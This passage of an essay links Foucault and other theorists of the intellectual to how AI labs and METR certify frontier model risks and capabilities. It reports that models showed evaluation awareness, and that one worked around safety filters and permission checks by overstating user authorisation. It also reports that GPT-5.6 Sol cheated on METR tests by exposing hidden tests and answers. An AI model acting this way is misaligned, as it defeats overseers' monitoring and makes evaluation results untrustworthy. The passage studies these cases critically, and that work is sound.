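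The criticism also applies to the Prisons Information Group. Someone chose the questions and decided which answers to print, and asking about food and visits steered prisoners towards those topics. Newspapers took notice partly because a professor at the Collège de France was involved, so the prisoners' words reached the public with help from the prestige that the group wanted to do without.

A defender can reply that in that same conversation Foucault called intellectuals part of the system of power, so he did not imagine himself outside it. The group also chose a method that gave prisoners far more room to speak than a book about them would have. These are fair points, but it is easier to admit that intellectuals in general have power than to explain what a particular one did with it. The best remedy is to publish who wrote the questions, how many people answered and what the editors left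 out. Spivak thought intellectuals had to go on representing others and should do so openly.

### Walzer on criticism without standards

The American political theorist Michael Walzer raised a different problem in a 1983 essay. He asked how intellectuals who give up universal ideas of justice can tell whether a local struggle has made things better. Foucault had compared schools, factories and hospitals to prisons, and wrote of a "carceral archipelago", a phrase that recalled the title of Solzhenitsyn's book about the Soviet camps. Walzer thought that Foucault could not explain why France was not like the camps, because that would have required him to say something good about liberal states and the limits they place on punishment.

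Hendricks (2000), in *Foucault's Prophecy*, reports that Walzer found Foucault's position nihilistic because it gave no reason to hope for improvement, and insisted that we still need universal intellectuals. She rejects the charge of nihilism but thinks Foucault invited it. He often said that he refused to be a prophet, someone who tells others what is good and what they must do, partly because people on the spot know more and would bear the risks. But if people ask an authority what to do and he says nothing, they may conclude that nothing can be done.

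Hendricks answers that Foucault's books work in two steps. *Discipline and Punish* opens with the gruesome public execution of Robert-François Damiens, who had tried to kill Louis XV in 1757, and readers feel relieved that modern punishment is more humane. As they read on about timetables, surveillance and training, they object that these methods violate people's autonomy. Foucault then suggests that the same methods helped to produce the modern idea of the autonomous individual. Readers end up using their own values to question those values. Hendricks calls an intellectual who works like this a "prophet in exile", because he uses a prophet's authority while encouraging people to doubt it.

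This is a good description of how the book affects many readers, and it shows that criticism can begin without a complete theory of justice, but it does not fully answer Walzer. The method works only on readers who already care about autonomy, and once they have learned to doubt that value, they still have to decide what to do about prisons. A prison doctor who wants to know whether isolation cells are better than straps needs some view about which harms matter most. She can get that view from the prisoners, from medical ethics or from the law, but all of these involve standards that go beyond her workplace.

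Foucault's late lectures on truth-telling suggest a partial answer. The philosopher Konrad Kebung argues in *Intelektual Spesifik Versus Intelektual Universal* (2016) that the true specific intellectual is the *parrhesiast*, the person who tells a dangerous truth. He contrasts this figure with the prophet, who speaks for a god about the future; the sage, who can keep wisdom private; and the teacher, who passes on a skill at little risk. The *parrhesiast* speaks plainly, in his own name, about the present. By this standard, specific intellectuals should be honest and accept the risks. But two honest and brave experts can still disagree about what is just, and in 1976 Foucault had defined the specific intellectual by a position, which a person can hold without courage.

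### Bourdieu's collective and Said's outsider

The sociologist Pierre Bourdieu, Foucault's colleague at the Collège de France, accepted much of the case for specific intellectuals but thought they were too weak on their own. From the late 1980s he argued for a "collective intellectual", in which researchers from many fields pool what they know and check one another's work before entering a public debate. An economist, a doctor and a lawyer could examine a proposed prison law together, and each would catch mistakes the others missed. After the French strikes of 1995 he helped found Raisons d'agir ("reasons to act"), a group that published short, cheap books by researchers on political questions.

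Bourdieu's proposal addresses the isolation Foucault had complained about and revives part of the idea of the universal intellectual. Bourdieu admired Zola, and attributed his influence to the independence French literature had won from church, state and market during the nineteenth century. Zola could challenge the army because his reputation did not depend on it. Bourdieu concluded that scholars should work together to defend the independence of their fields, because their authority comes from that independence.

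The weakness of the idea is that a group of researchers can share a blind spot, and their agreement will then make an error look more certain. Someone must also decide who belongs to the collective. If only people with university posts can join, prisoners and their families are excluded again.

Edward Said, a Palestinian-American literary critic, distrusted professional posts altogether. In *Representations of the Intellectual* (1994) he described the intellectual as an exile and a disturber of the status quo, who may live in a society for a lifetime without fully belonging to it. As Hendricks explains, Said's exile lives in a "median state", with some ties to the old home and some to the new, and so sees both from a distance. Said also defended a single standard of conduct for all governments, which Foucault would probably have rejected. He expected an intellectual who condemns torture by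 an enemy state to condemn it by an ally too.

Said thought specialists come under pressure to please whoever certifies and employs them, so he praised the amateur, who speaks out of concern and not for a career. One of his examples was the linguist Noam Chomsky. Mathematicians listened to Chomsky's ideas about language without asking whether he had a degree in mathematics, but foreign-policy experts tried to dismiss his criticism of American policy because he had no credentials in their field.

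The example shows how a demand for credentials can protect a profession from an argument its members would rather not answer. Foucault could reply that outsiders often lack the facts. Chomsky could work from newspapers and published government documents, but no outsider could have reported what Édith Rose saw in Toul. Her post also put her under the authority of the prison service, whereas Chomsky's university had no stake in the policies he attacked. Outsiders are therefore most useful where the evidence is public, and much less useful where an institution controls it.

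## How AI companies certify claims about their own models

A frontier lab controls most of the evidence about its own models and is also the first to announce how dangerous they are. On 9 November 2026, Anthropic released one model under two names. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), anyone can use Fable 5.2, which has strong safeguards against misuse in biology and cybersecurity. Organisations doing beneficial work in those fields can apply for Mythos 5.2, which has looser safeguards.

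A system card is the document in which a lab reports its tests of a model and its conclusions about the risks. Anthropic concluded in the system card that the model does not cross the company's threshold for helping people develop new chemical or biological weapons. Hardly anyone outside the company can check this claim, so it is a good example to trace from the rule behind it to the release that followed.

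### Testing for a rare expert

The threshold belongs to Anthropic's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in which the company sets out which dangers it tests for and what it will do about them. It covers four threats. The definitions below are simplified from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the preceding version of the model, Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1. (A misaligned model is one that pursues aims its developers did not intend.)

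| Threat | What puts a model in this category | Conclusion, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Known chemical or biological weapons (CB-1) | It significantly helps people with basic technical training to make and use one | Treated as crossed, as a precaution |
| New chemical or biological weapons (CB-2) | It can replace one of the few world-leading specialists such a project would otherwise have to recruit | Not crossed |
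| Misaligned models in high-stakes settings | People rely on it heavily, it has access to sensitive assets, and it could act against their wishes and hide it | Applies, with "low" risk |
| Automated research | It fully automates or dramatically speeds up the work of large, top-tier research teams | Not crossed |

The blogger Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, went through the November card and found the last three conclusions unchanged.

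CB-2 is especially hard to test because it concerns a whole project, and no lab can ask a team to build a new weapon and see whether it succeeds. Anthropic therefore uses substitute tests. For Mythos 5.1, specialists in biological and chemical defence planned a catastrophe with a version of the model that had its safety training removed. They scored its help from 0, for nothing beyond a simple web search, to 4, for the rare insights of a world-leading expert. The biologists' median score was 2. Two chemists found the model as useful as a knowledgeable specialist, while a third gave it 0. No expert has yet given any Anthropic model a 4.

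In another exercise, five biologists with doctorates and a group of people skilled in using language models had 16 hours to plan a defence against an engineered crop fungus, a harmless stand-in for weapons work. The graders could not reliably tell the plant specialists' plans from the generalists', and the best generalist team beat one of the specialist teams on every measure. The firm that ran the exercise concluded that the generalists had largely closed the gap in expertise, and Anthropic agreed. This result is closer to the threshold than the "not" in the table suggests, although a plant pathologist with a doctorate is still some way from a world-leading specialist.

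Anthropic ran bigger exercises of this kind for Mythos 5.2, one about viruses that infect bacteria and one about rare earths. In the passages that Mowshowitz quotes, 27 of the 32 participants said they could not have finished in the time available without the model. Graders estimated that the same work would have taken 15 working days without it, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5, which Anthropic had released seven weeks earlier. But no plan scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model kept making subtle errors of judgement, such as citing only loosely relevant papers.

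These numbers do not settle the matter, because Anthropic has not said what number would, though it does publish cutoff scores for some of its CB-1 tests. The cutoff on two long virology tasks was 0.80, Mythos 5.1 scored 0.81 and 0.87, and Anthropic concluded that the model may have crossed the CB-1 threshold. For CB-2, Anthropic relied on a list of model weaknesses, including a shortage of new ideas, poor strategic judgement and mistakes that only an expert would catch. Mowshowitz agrees with the decision for 5.2 but calls the method "vibes" and asks what higher score would have changed the decision. He also doubts that the method will give warning before somebody finds a way around the weaknesses.

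The problem would remain even with better numbers. Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, describes safety claims as claims that something is absent, which no number of failed attempts to find it can prove. Someone eventually has to decide that the testers tried hard enough.

Anthropic then used that decision as a precedent. Three weeks after the Mythos 5.1 card, it published its *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5. It judged that Opus 5.5 did not cross CB-2, partly because the model had not improved on several of the weaknesses that had kept Mythos 5.1 below that threshold. This is a sensible way to save work, but any mistake in the first judgement carries over to the second.

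Anthropic decided that Mythos 5.1 was below the threshold but still restricted access to the riskier kinds of biology research, as it had with Mythos 5. In the terms of Foucault's "it is true, therefore I submit", the company submitted without accepting that the model had reached the threshold. This is reassuring about the safeguards, but it also makes the published threshold a poor guide to when Anthropic will add or remove them, since it adopted them voluntarily and can presumably lift them at will.

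### Models that can tell they are being tested

Another problem with testing whether a model is misaligned is that the model may recognise the test and behave differently. Anthropic looks for this with tools that examine a model's internal workings. It found signs that the model was treating the situation as a test, and that this had affected a concrete choice, in 43% of its audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, compared with 35% for Mythos 5.1. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how much this changes the model's behaviour. Without such an estimate, readers do not know how much to discount a good audit result.

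Anthropic also monitors how its models behave when its own staff use them. For Mythos 5.1, it reported rare cases in which the model worked around safety filters or broken permission checks, sometimes by overstating what the user had authorised. These cases made up fewer than 0.01% of monitored outputs, and in them the model was trying to finish the user's task rather than pursue an aim of its own. But the same card describes the model as among the most capable Anthropic has tested at controlling what appears in its written reasoning and at completing covert side tasks without detection. Anthropic took this as weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor, which makes the low count a little less reassuring.

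The public knows about embarrassing findings like these because Anthropic chose to publish them. That counts in the company's favour, but nobody outside the company can tell what it chose to leave out.

### Who decides, and who can look

Anthropic announces its conclusions as "we". Under the version of the policy that took effect in October 2024, the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer made the final decision, then had to share it with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust. The trust's members own no shares in Anthropic and choose some of its directors. Since April 2026 the trust has also been able to request an outside review of the company's risk reports and approve the reviewers. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, an article about the August 2026 risk report, notes that the trust had not requested an outside review.

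A risk report covers all of a company's models, whereas a system card covers one release. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) is 186 pages long. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026) reported that the company also disclosed a model more capable than Mythos 5 that the public could not use. But Anthropic ran most of the tests for Mythos 5.1 itself. It also redacted an entire appendix from its February risk report and an account of one incident from the August one.

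Claude, Anthropic's own model, did get to read about that incident, and the August report includes Claude's review of the misalignment risk assessment. A model may well catch errors that tired staff have missed. But using the review to check whether Anthropic's models are trustworthy is circular, because the review's value depends on whether they are.

The practice also bears on a general worry about such documents that Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) raise in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*. People used to be able to assume that whoever produced a careful safety argument understood the system. Under time pressure, and with AI drafting the text, a company can now produce a coherent document that no decision-maker has really grasped. Barrett and colleagues propose that the person who signs also submit a statement of what they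 do and don't understand, which others could test by asking them to explain, predict and respond to challenges. They have worked through two examples on paper but have not yet tried the tests on anyone.

The August report also shows how long an accepted claim can be wrong. rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a summary for security specialists, highlights the company's disclosure of an eleven-month gap in its classifiers, the automatic filters that block dangerous requests. Anthropic had not noticed the gap earlier, and afterwards it raised its rating of the risk from known weapons. According to The Next Web, 133 million chats with contractors ran without the filters. Anyone relying on Anthropic's account of its safeguards during those months had a less accurate picture than the company itself realized.

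In the same report, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misalignment from "very low" to "low". It later explained that incidents during cybersecurity tests had made it less certain. It was reasonable for a few incidents to change a judgement that rested on long chains of argument, but the change suggests that the earlier "very low" was less secure than it sounded.

### Thresholds that move

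Anthropic (2026) lists eight versions of its policy between September 2023 and May 2026. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI policy research organisation GovAI, notes that the first version committed Anthropic to pausing development if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next danger level. Version 3.0, in February 2026, was a complete rewrite built around published safety goals and regular risk reports. In April Anthropic clarified that it remained free to pause even where the policy did not require it, a freedom it would have had without any policy.

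The change to CB-2 matters most for the claim about Mythos 5. Anthropic revised the threshold on 26 May 2026, explaining that it wanted to track the real danger better. According to The Next Web, the threshold used to cover a model that could "significantly help" people trying to make new weapons, and now covers one that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, published two weeks after the revision, puts Mythos 5 below the threshold, though it calls the decision "a much less clear judgment than for previous models" and states that the model without safeguards could significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors.

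Under the old wording, as The Next Web gives it, that sounds very much like a model that crosses the threshold. The new wording may still be better. A good textbook also significantly helps a weapons team, and if a shortage of brilliant specialists is what prevents new weapons, then a threshold should be about replacing them. The timing doesn't prove that Anthropic changed the threshold to avoid crossing it. But "does not cross CB-2" could be false in early May and true in June of a model that had not changed. As with the "poorly structured personality" in the French court reports, whoever defines the category partly decides what will make the statement true.

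Anthropic has also changed its threshold for automated research. In March 2025 it split the threshold in two, with one level for a model that could do all the work of an entry-level AI researcher and another for a model that could dramatically accelerate progress. On 10 February 2026 it concluded that its latest model, Opus 4.6, had not crossed the relevant level, but admitted that ruling this out was getting harder and depended on assessments "more subjective than we would like". Version 3.0 followed two weeks later. Anthropic's main test is now whether AI has doubled the company's rate of progress. In April it specified that progress means the overall growth of AI capabilities, not the productivity of its researchers.

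Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* estimates that if researchers worked four times as fast, AI progress would be only about 1.75 times as fast, because research also needs computing power and time for experiments to run. On that estimate, Anthropic's researchers could speed up fourfold and the company would still be below the threshold. The post's author doubts that the staff are anywhere near four times as productive.

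Mythos 5.2 may be close to the threshold anyway. A few days before Mowshowitz wrote about the model, METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI models can do, estimated that AI was speeding up research inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly as much as 3. Anthropic still concluded that the model did not cross the threshold, which Mowshowitz disputes. He has the stronger argument, at least about how confident Anthropic should be, because an estimate that could be as high as 3 does not rule out a doubling. Anthropic can answer that the doubling has to be sustained and caused by AI. That is correct, but these conditions also make it harder to recognise that a model has crossed the threshold until some time afterwards.

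In *Anthropic Risk Report*, a separate review of the August report, Mowshowitz finds it odd that Anthropic leaves cyberattacks out of its main threats. The company tests for them and reports the results, but no threshold of this kind depends on them. The omission looks odder since Anthropic and OpenAI announced in December 2026 that unreleased models had found weaknesses in cryptography that protects the internet.

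Competition can also change the rules. *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) describes similar frameworks at OpenAI and at Google DeepMind, which calls its thresholds Critical Capability Levels. It points out that Anthropic has allowed for lower safeguards if another developer crosses a threshold without them, and Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has an appendix about competitors. The reasoning is that one careful company cannot keep the world safe alone. This may be right, but it makes the consequences of judging a model dangerous depend partly on how other companies behave.

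### What the law punishes

Until recently, a lab that misdescribed its models' dangers risked little beyond its reputation. California changed this with the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which has applied since 1 January 2026. Developers of the most capable models must now publish a report for each new model they release. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish and follow a safety framework, and their reports must summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and how far outside evaluators took part. Catastrophic risk roughly means the risk that a model contributes to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does over $1 billion in damage, for example through a biological weapon.

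SB 53 also forbids developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage it. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation from a large developer. But the rule exempts statements made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances, so an honest and reasonable mistake by Anthropic about Mythos 5.2 would not break it.

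The exemption is hard to avoid, since few companies would publish a frank judgement about an uncertain danger if being wrong were illegal. But it means the law protects readers against lying much better than against error. The law is also limited because each company writes the framework it must follow, so a lab with demanding thresholds takes on more legal risk than a lab with vague ones. If Anthropic redefines a threshold, it must publish the new version with a justification within 30 days, but it does not need the state's approval.

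The European Union relies more on a regulator. Its AI Act has required developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks since August 2025, and it gave the European Commission power to enforce this from 2 August 2026, with fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The code of practice for general-purpose AI, which the Commission published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply. (The amendment of July 2026 that postponed the Act's duties for high-risk AI systems concerned a different set of rules.)

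A company that signs the code's chapter on safety has to adopt a framework, decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable, and send the Commission's AI Office a report with its reasons before it puts the model on the market. It has to publish only a summary, and only where that is needed to assess or reduce the risks. European officials can therefore learn more than the public and may ask for more information, but the company still makes the judgement that the risk is acceptable.

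Anthropic now uses a single compliance document for both sets of rules, which it lists in the Mythos 5.1 card alongside its own policy. GovAI notes that company frameworks like Anthropic's were a foundation for the California and EU laws and for New York's RAISE Act. This resembles the circle that Foucault described in the courts. The labs invented a procedure for judging their own models, legislators who had no better procedure wrote it into law, and the labs' judgements gained legal standing. The public is probably safer than when the frameworks were only promises, but a procedure that governments have adopted is harder to replace if it turns out to miss the danger.

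### How much the documents reveal

There are few studies of these disclosures, and most are small. The average score on the Foundation Model Transparency Index has fallen, but the index wasn't designed to assess whether the reasoning behind a particular risk decision is sound. Judging that requires someone to go through the argument step by step.

In an independent assessment of the public evidence about Mythos 5.1 and CB-2, MCNAIR noted how heavily the decision depends on exercises with human experts, which are slow and difficult to repeat. The newest automated test for CB-2 that the reviewers knew of dated from May 2026, three months and at least one major model earlier.

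METR (2026) reviewed what Anthropic wrote about automated research in its February risk report and found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a negative one when summarizing a survey of its staff about their use of the model. METR recommended a bigger sample, more finely graded answers and other sources of evidence. It also objected that Anthropic's argument overlooked the possibility that AI could substantially speed up research long before fully automating it. The survey error probably did not change the conclusion, but it affected evidence for one of the risk report's most important claims, and an outsider had to point it out publicly.

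METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* lists the unpublished material that Anthropic shared with METR, including an internal review of the report and some results of Anthropic's monitoring for faster research.

Navaie checked ten papers on AI alignment, the problem of making models behave as people intend. Nine discussed their limitations properly, but none cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external attempt to break its main claim. This was a small pilot with one person coding the papers, and it covered research papers rather than system cards. Still, Anthropic's documents follow a similar pattern. The company is candid about its uncertainty, but readers have few ways to check its claims.

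### The labs' case for testing themselves

The labs can answer much of this by arguing that only they have the access and skill to test a model in time. Testers need versions with the safety training removed, which would be dangerous to distribute widely. Some of the best evidence comes from watching thousands of employees use a model for months. Time is also short. Anthropic's frontier releases in 2026 included models on 9 June, 1 September, 22 September and 9 November. METR's review of the February report came out on 8 May, more than two months after the report. A regulator that required such a review before every release would delay each model for longer than it now stays at the frontier.

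This is a strong argument for letting labs run the tests, at least until other testers have similar access, but a weaker one for letting them decide alone what the results mean. METR found the missing answer without repeating Anthropic's survey, and Mowshowitz used a published estimate to question the research decision. The labs are also partly responsible for the shortage of time because they choose when to release, although each can fairly reply that a competitor would not wait.

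Mengesha suggests that labs disclose both the signals they watch for and the reasoning that will turn a signal into an action, and file that reasoning with a public authority beforehand. For CB-2, this could be as simple as announcing before the next exercise what feasibility score or expert verdict would count as crossing the threshold. Anthropic would still run the exercise and grade the plans, but if the result was above the mark, it would have to either accept that the model had crossed the threshold or explain publicly why the mark was wrong.

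## How outside evaluators turn tests into accepted measurements

Announcing a threshold beforehand helps only if there is a sound way to measure whether a model has reached it. The most cited measurement of AI ability comes from METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), the nonprofit that found the missing answer in Anthropic's staff survey. METR began as a project of the Alignment Research Center, another nonprofit, and became independent in December 2023.

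In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), Thomas Kwa and colleagues at METR proposed comparing models by their "time horizon", the human working time of tasks that a model is predicted to complete at a stated rate, usually 50%. A model with a two-hour horizon should complete about half of the tasks that take a skilled person two hours. The idea probably caught on because everyone knows how long two hours is, while few people know what a benchmark score of 62 means. METR also found that the horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and its graph of this trend became famous.

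### From tasks to a curve

METR first has to choose the tasks. Version 1.1 of its collection, which it used for most of 2026, has 228 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. They take a person anywhere from about a second to 30 hours. According to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the page where METR posts its results, a program must be able to score every answer, and each task must make sense to someone who has never seen the project. These rules keep the test fair to both people and models, but they exclude most office work.

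Next, METR pays specialists with an average of about five years of relevant experience to do the tasks as quickly as they can. METR takes the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts, so that one very slow attempt doesn't dominate. If nobody has finished a task, a researcher estimates how long it would take.

METR then connects the model to a scaffold, software that lets the model run commands and see the results. Staff adjust the scaffold on a small set of practice tasks, because a badly connected model can fail for reasons unrelated to its ability. After that, the model attempts each real task six times.

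Staff also have to check for cheating, such as finding the hidden answers instead of solving the problem. Language models and keyword searches flag suspicious attempts, which several people then review. Any attempt they judge to be cheating normally counts as a failure.

By this stage METR has a human time and a success rate for every task, and it fits a curve to them:

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−b(log₂ h − log₂ t)))

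Here p is the predicted chance of success, t is the length of the task, h is the 50% horizon, and b is the slope, which sets how fast success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the logarithms cancel and p is one half. (METR uses natural logarithms, which changes the value of b but not the curve.)

Suppose h is 120 minutes and b is 0.6. A 480-minute task is two doublings longer than the horizon, so the exponent is 2 × 0.6, or 1.2. Since e to the power 1.2 is about 3.32, p is 1/(1 + 3.32), or about 23%. An 80% chance of success means odds of 4 to 1, and the natural logarithm of 4 is about 1.39. Dividing by 0.6 gives 2.31 halvings, which bring 120 minutes down to about 24. The same model therefore has a horizon of two hours at 50% success and about 24 minutes at 80%.

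The process takes at least a week or two. METR publishes an estimate once the model is public and METR is willing to defend the number. It skips some models, so the graph is incomplete.

On the same page METR corrects several misreadings. A two-hour horizon doesn't mean that a model can work alone for two hours, since models usually finish much faster than people. Nor does it mean that the model has an even chance of succeeding at every two-hour task. GPT-5, whose horizon was about two hours and 17 minutes, always succeeded on about a third of the tasks near that length and always failed on another third. The human in the comparison is new to the project, such as a freelance contractor, and works more slowly than an experienced employee would.

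### Where the numbers become unreliable

The best models can already do most of the short tasks, so their scores depend on the long ones, where METR has the least data. Version 1.1 contains 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and METR had measured human times for only five of them.

In a post for METR, Alexander Barry estimated how much errors in task length matter. He found that about 80% of single human attempts fall within a factor of three of a task's true length, and about 80% of researchers' estimates within a factor of four. The tasks that look longest are more likely to have overestimated lengths, which probably makes the best models look better than they are. Barry's rough correction is about 30%, though he could not rule out anything from zero to 60%.

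He also explained a mistake that METR had fixed on 3 March 2026. Its fitting program contained a penalty on steep slopes, which made every curve slightly too flat. A flatter curve falls to 50% at a longer task length, so strong models seemed able to handle longer tasks than they could. Removing the penalty cut recent models' estimated horizons by up to 20%.

The method can even lower a model's score when its results improve. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about 12 hours, although it failed a few very easy tasks. When Barry altered the data so that it passed every task shorter than 15 minutes, the horizon fell to nine hours, because the easy failures had made the curve flatter and without them it could drop more steeply. A few long tasks also affect the score. Leaving out the tasks METR had made public cut the horizon by 40%, mainly because Opus 4.6 had done well on a handful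 of research problems. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained the model on them.

METR's published margin of error is wider than any of these adjustments. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives the range for Opus 4.6 as 5.3 to 66 hours. METR added Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026 and reported only "at least 16 hours" for it, with a range of 8.5 to 55. METR also warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks.

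The growth rate also depends on the choice of tasks. When METR expanded its collection from 170 tasks to 228, the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. The models had not changed, but the estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55% and the estimate for one version of GPT-4 fell by 57%. METR thinks the new collection is better, and the old and new estimates mostly lie within each other's margins of error. Still, extrapolating several years ahead would give quite different dates with the two versions.

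### Three scores for one model

In June 2026 METR (2026) published its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's new flagship model. Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same scaffold. In one task it hid code in a trial submission to reveal the secret tests, and in another it extracted source code that revealed the expected answer. The result depended almost entirely on how METR treated these attempts to cheat.

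| Treatment of cheating | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure, METR's usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave it out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the reliable range |

Statistics can't settle which row is right. The usual rule counts cheating as failure, which may understate the ability of a model that could have done the work honestly. Counting cheating as success credits the model with work it never did, and leaving those attempts out removes several of the long tasks that matter most. METR considered none of the three numbers a robust measurement.

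METR nevertheless concluded that Sol could not fully automate AI research and did not reach OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for self-improvement. It based this on other test scores, which OpenAI had supplied, and on the long-term trend in AI abilities. The conclusion was probably right, and OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) also put the model below the lower "High" threshold. But METR's role was to provide an outside check, and a check that relies on the company's own scores is less independent than it looks. The trend is also weak evidence here, because a warning is most valuable when a model departs from the trend.

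METR's remedy was a harder test. In November it published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), whose full title adds that they "are getting harder to measure". Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of an MIT Technology Review article, reports that METR added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Some abilities were still improving exponentially, but models did worse when the work required judgement. In one task, models designed new AI evaluations, none of which METR's staff found useful. Tasks like this are closer to real research, but their scores depend on what the graders think is useful, a problem that did not arise when a program marked each answer right or wrong.

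### How the graph travelled

Forecasters started using METR's graph early. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* quotes the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, calling METR's test the best one available "for extrapolating to very capable AIs". Cotra, who now works at METR, predicted in January 2026 that the longest horizon at the end of the year would be about 24 hours. By early March, METR's estimate for Opus 4.6 was already about 12 hours, and she decided her forecast had been much too conservative.

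This makes the graph what Foucault called a site of veridiction. Cotra used it to check her forecast, much as economists used the price of grain to judge a minister's policy. Like a price, the graph is hard to interpret, because a jump might come from a better model or from a few unusual tasks. Aware of this, Cotra told her readers not to take the 12-hour figure literally.

Other writers were less careful. Coast FM's *AI is developing so fast it is becoming hard to measure* (2026) reported that, according to METR, AI was "getting twice as good" roughly every seven months. METR had found that the length of the tasks was doubling, rather than AI's ability. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that no measure of AI ability has a scale like Celsius, on which one more degree always adds the same amount of heat. Going from one hour to two may be a bigger or smaller advance than going from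 eight to sixteen. Even Newsroom America, which mentions that people often misinterpret the graph, gives the original doubling time as four months. The original figure was seven, and four is close to METR's later estimate for recent models.

Journalists reported the caveats more fully when they covered GPT-5.6 Sol. The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests* and eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol's Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) both explained that the estimate ranged from 11.3 hours to over 270, depending on the scoring. This is probably because the uncertainty was the news here, whereas it would complicate a story about rapid progress. These are only a few articles, so the pattern may not hold more widely.

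The graph has also reached policymakers. *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress*, an explainer with advice for policymakers, calls it a key reference for the International AI Safety Report, a survey of the evidence that governments use. The explainer notes that some people dispute the method and that a METR researcher has replied. METR's president, Chris Painter, also gave written testimony to the US Senate in September 2026 about incidents involving AI agents, according to METR's *Updates*.

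METR is partly to blame for the lost caveats. The 2025 paper listed five ways in which its tasks are easier or tidier than real work, but METR's short summary described the method as measuring "the length of tasks AI agents can complete". People can share that description and the graph without the paper. In general remarks on communicating its research, METR (2025) said it is difficult to prevent predictable misreadings without bending results to fit its own views. In January 2026, about nine months after the graph began circulating, Kwa wrote in a post for METR (2026) that many people overstate how precise the measurements are and draw conclusions that the evidence doesn't fully support.

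### Critics and replies

Witkin thinks the graph cannot be fixed, mainly because of how METR measured the time humans took on the tasks. METR recruited its testers mostly through its employees' professional networks and based the time for each task in the original set on about three successful attempts. It also paid testers $50–100 an hour, so slower work earned more money. It offered bonuses for speed and success, but only the fastest person on each task got the speed bonus, and Witkin argues that most testers still had a reason to take their time.

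He has no measurement of how much the pay slowed anyone down. His better evidence comes from METR, which had some testers fix problems in its own software. The engineers who maintained that software did the same jobs 5 to 18 times faster. If the right expert could do a five-hour task in one hour, calling it a five-hour task exaggerates what a model can replace.

METR accepts much of this and says its times probably overestimate how long an expert would need. It replies that the comparison is with a newcomer, and that the trend matters more than the level. If every human time were ten times too long, the error would be 3.3 doublings. At seven months per doubling, any given milestone would arrive only about two years later than the graph suggests.

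Witkin replies that the error may vary by task. Experts can save little time on a one-minute task, but they may save a great deal on one that takes a newcomer two days. Suppose METR's one-hour tasks take an expert an hour, but its 16-hour tasks would take an expert only four. A model that progresses from the first to the second doubles its horizon four times on METR's graph but only twice in expert time, so the true growth is half as fast as the graph shows. METR's margins of error would not reveal this, because METR calculates them as if the human times were exact. This is his strongest objection, and METR could answer it by having experts redo some of the long tasks.

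He also worried that models had seen many of the answers in training, because a large share of the tasks or their solutions were public. That objection is now somewhat weaker. Barry found that only about 15% of the version 1.1 tasks were public, and that leaving them out usually changed the 50% horizon by no more than 10%, with Opus 4.6 the exception.

*(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, an independent reanalysis, found that four growth curves fit the data equally well. One curve predicts a horizon of 125 years between 2031 and 2033, and another between 2028 and 2032. The reanalysis also concluded that METR's 80% horizons are about ten times too long, whereas Barry thought most reasonable changes to the method would make them longer. METR's curve describes a task of typical difficulty for its length, while the reanalysis accounts for some two-hour tasks being far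 harder than others. The reanalysis's estimate is therefore more suitable for someone who wants to give a model a whole week's assorted work.

A model's measured horizon depends heavily on how the horizon is defined. *Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)* applies a different definition to METR's data and gets the figure in its title, which is more than 800,000 years. The figure is so large because Claude Opus 4.5 did about as well as METR's human testers, so the point where people overtake the model is almost infinitely far away. If well-motivated people could do twice as well on the longest tasks, the horizon would be 35.9 minutes.

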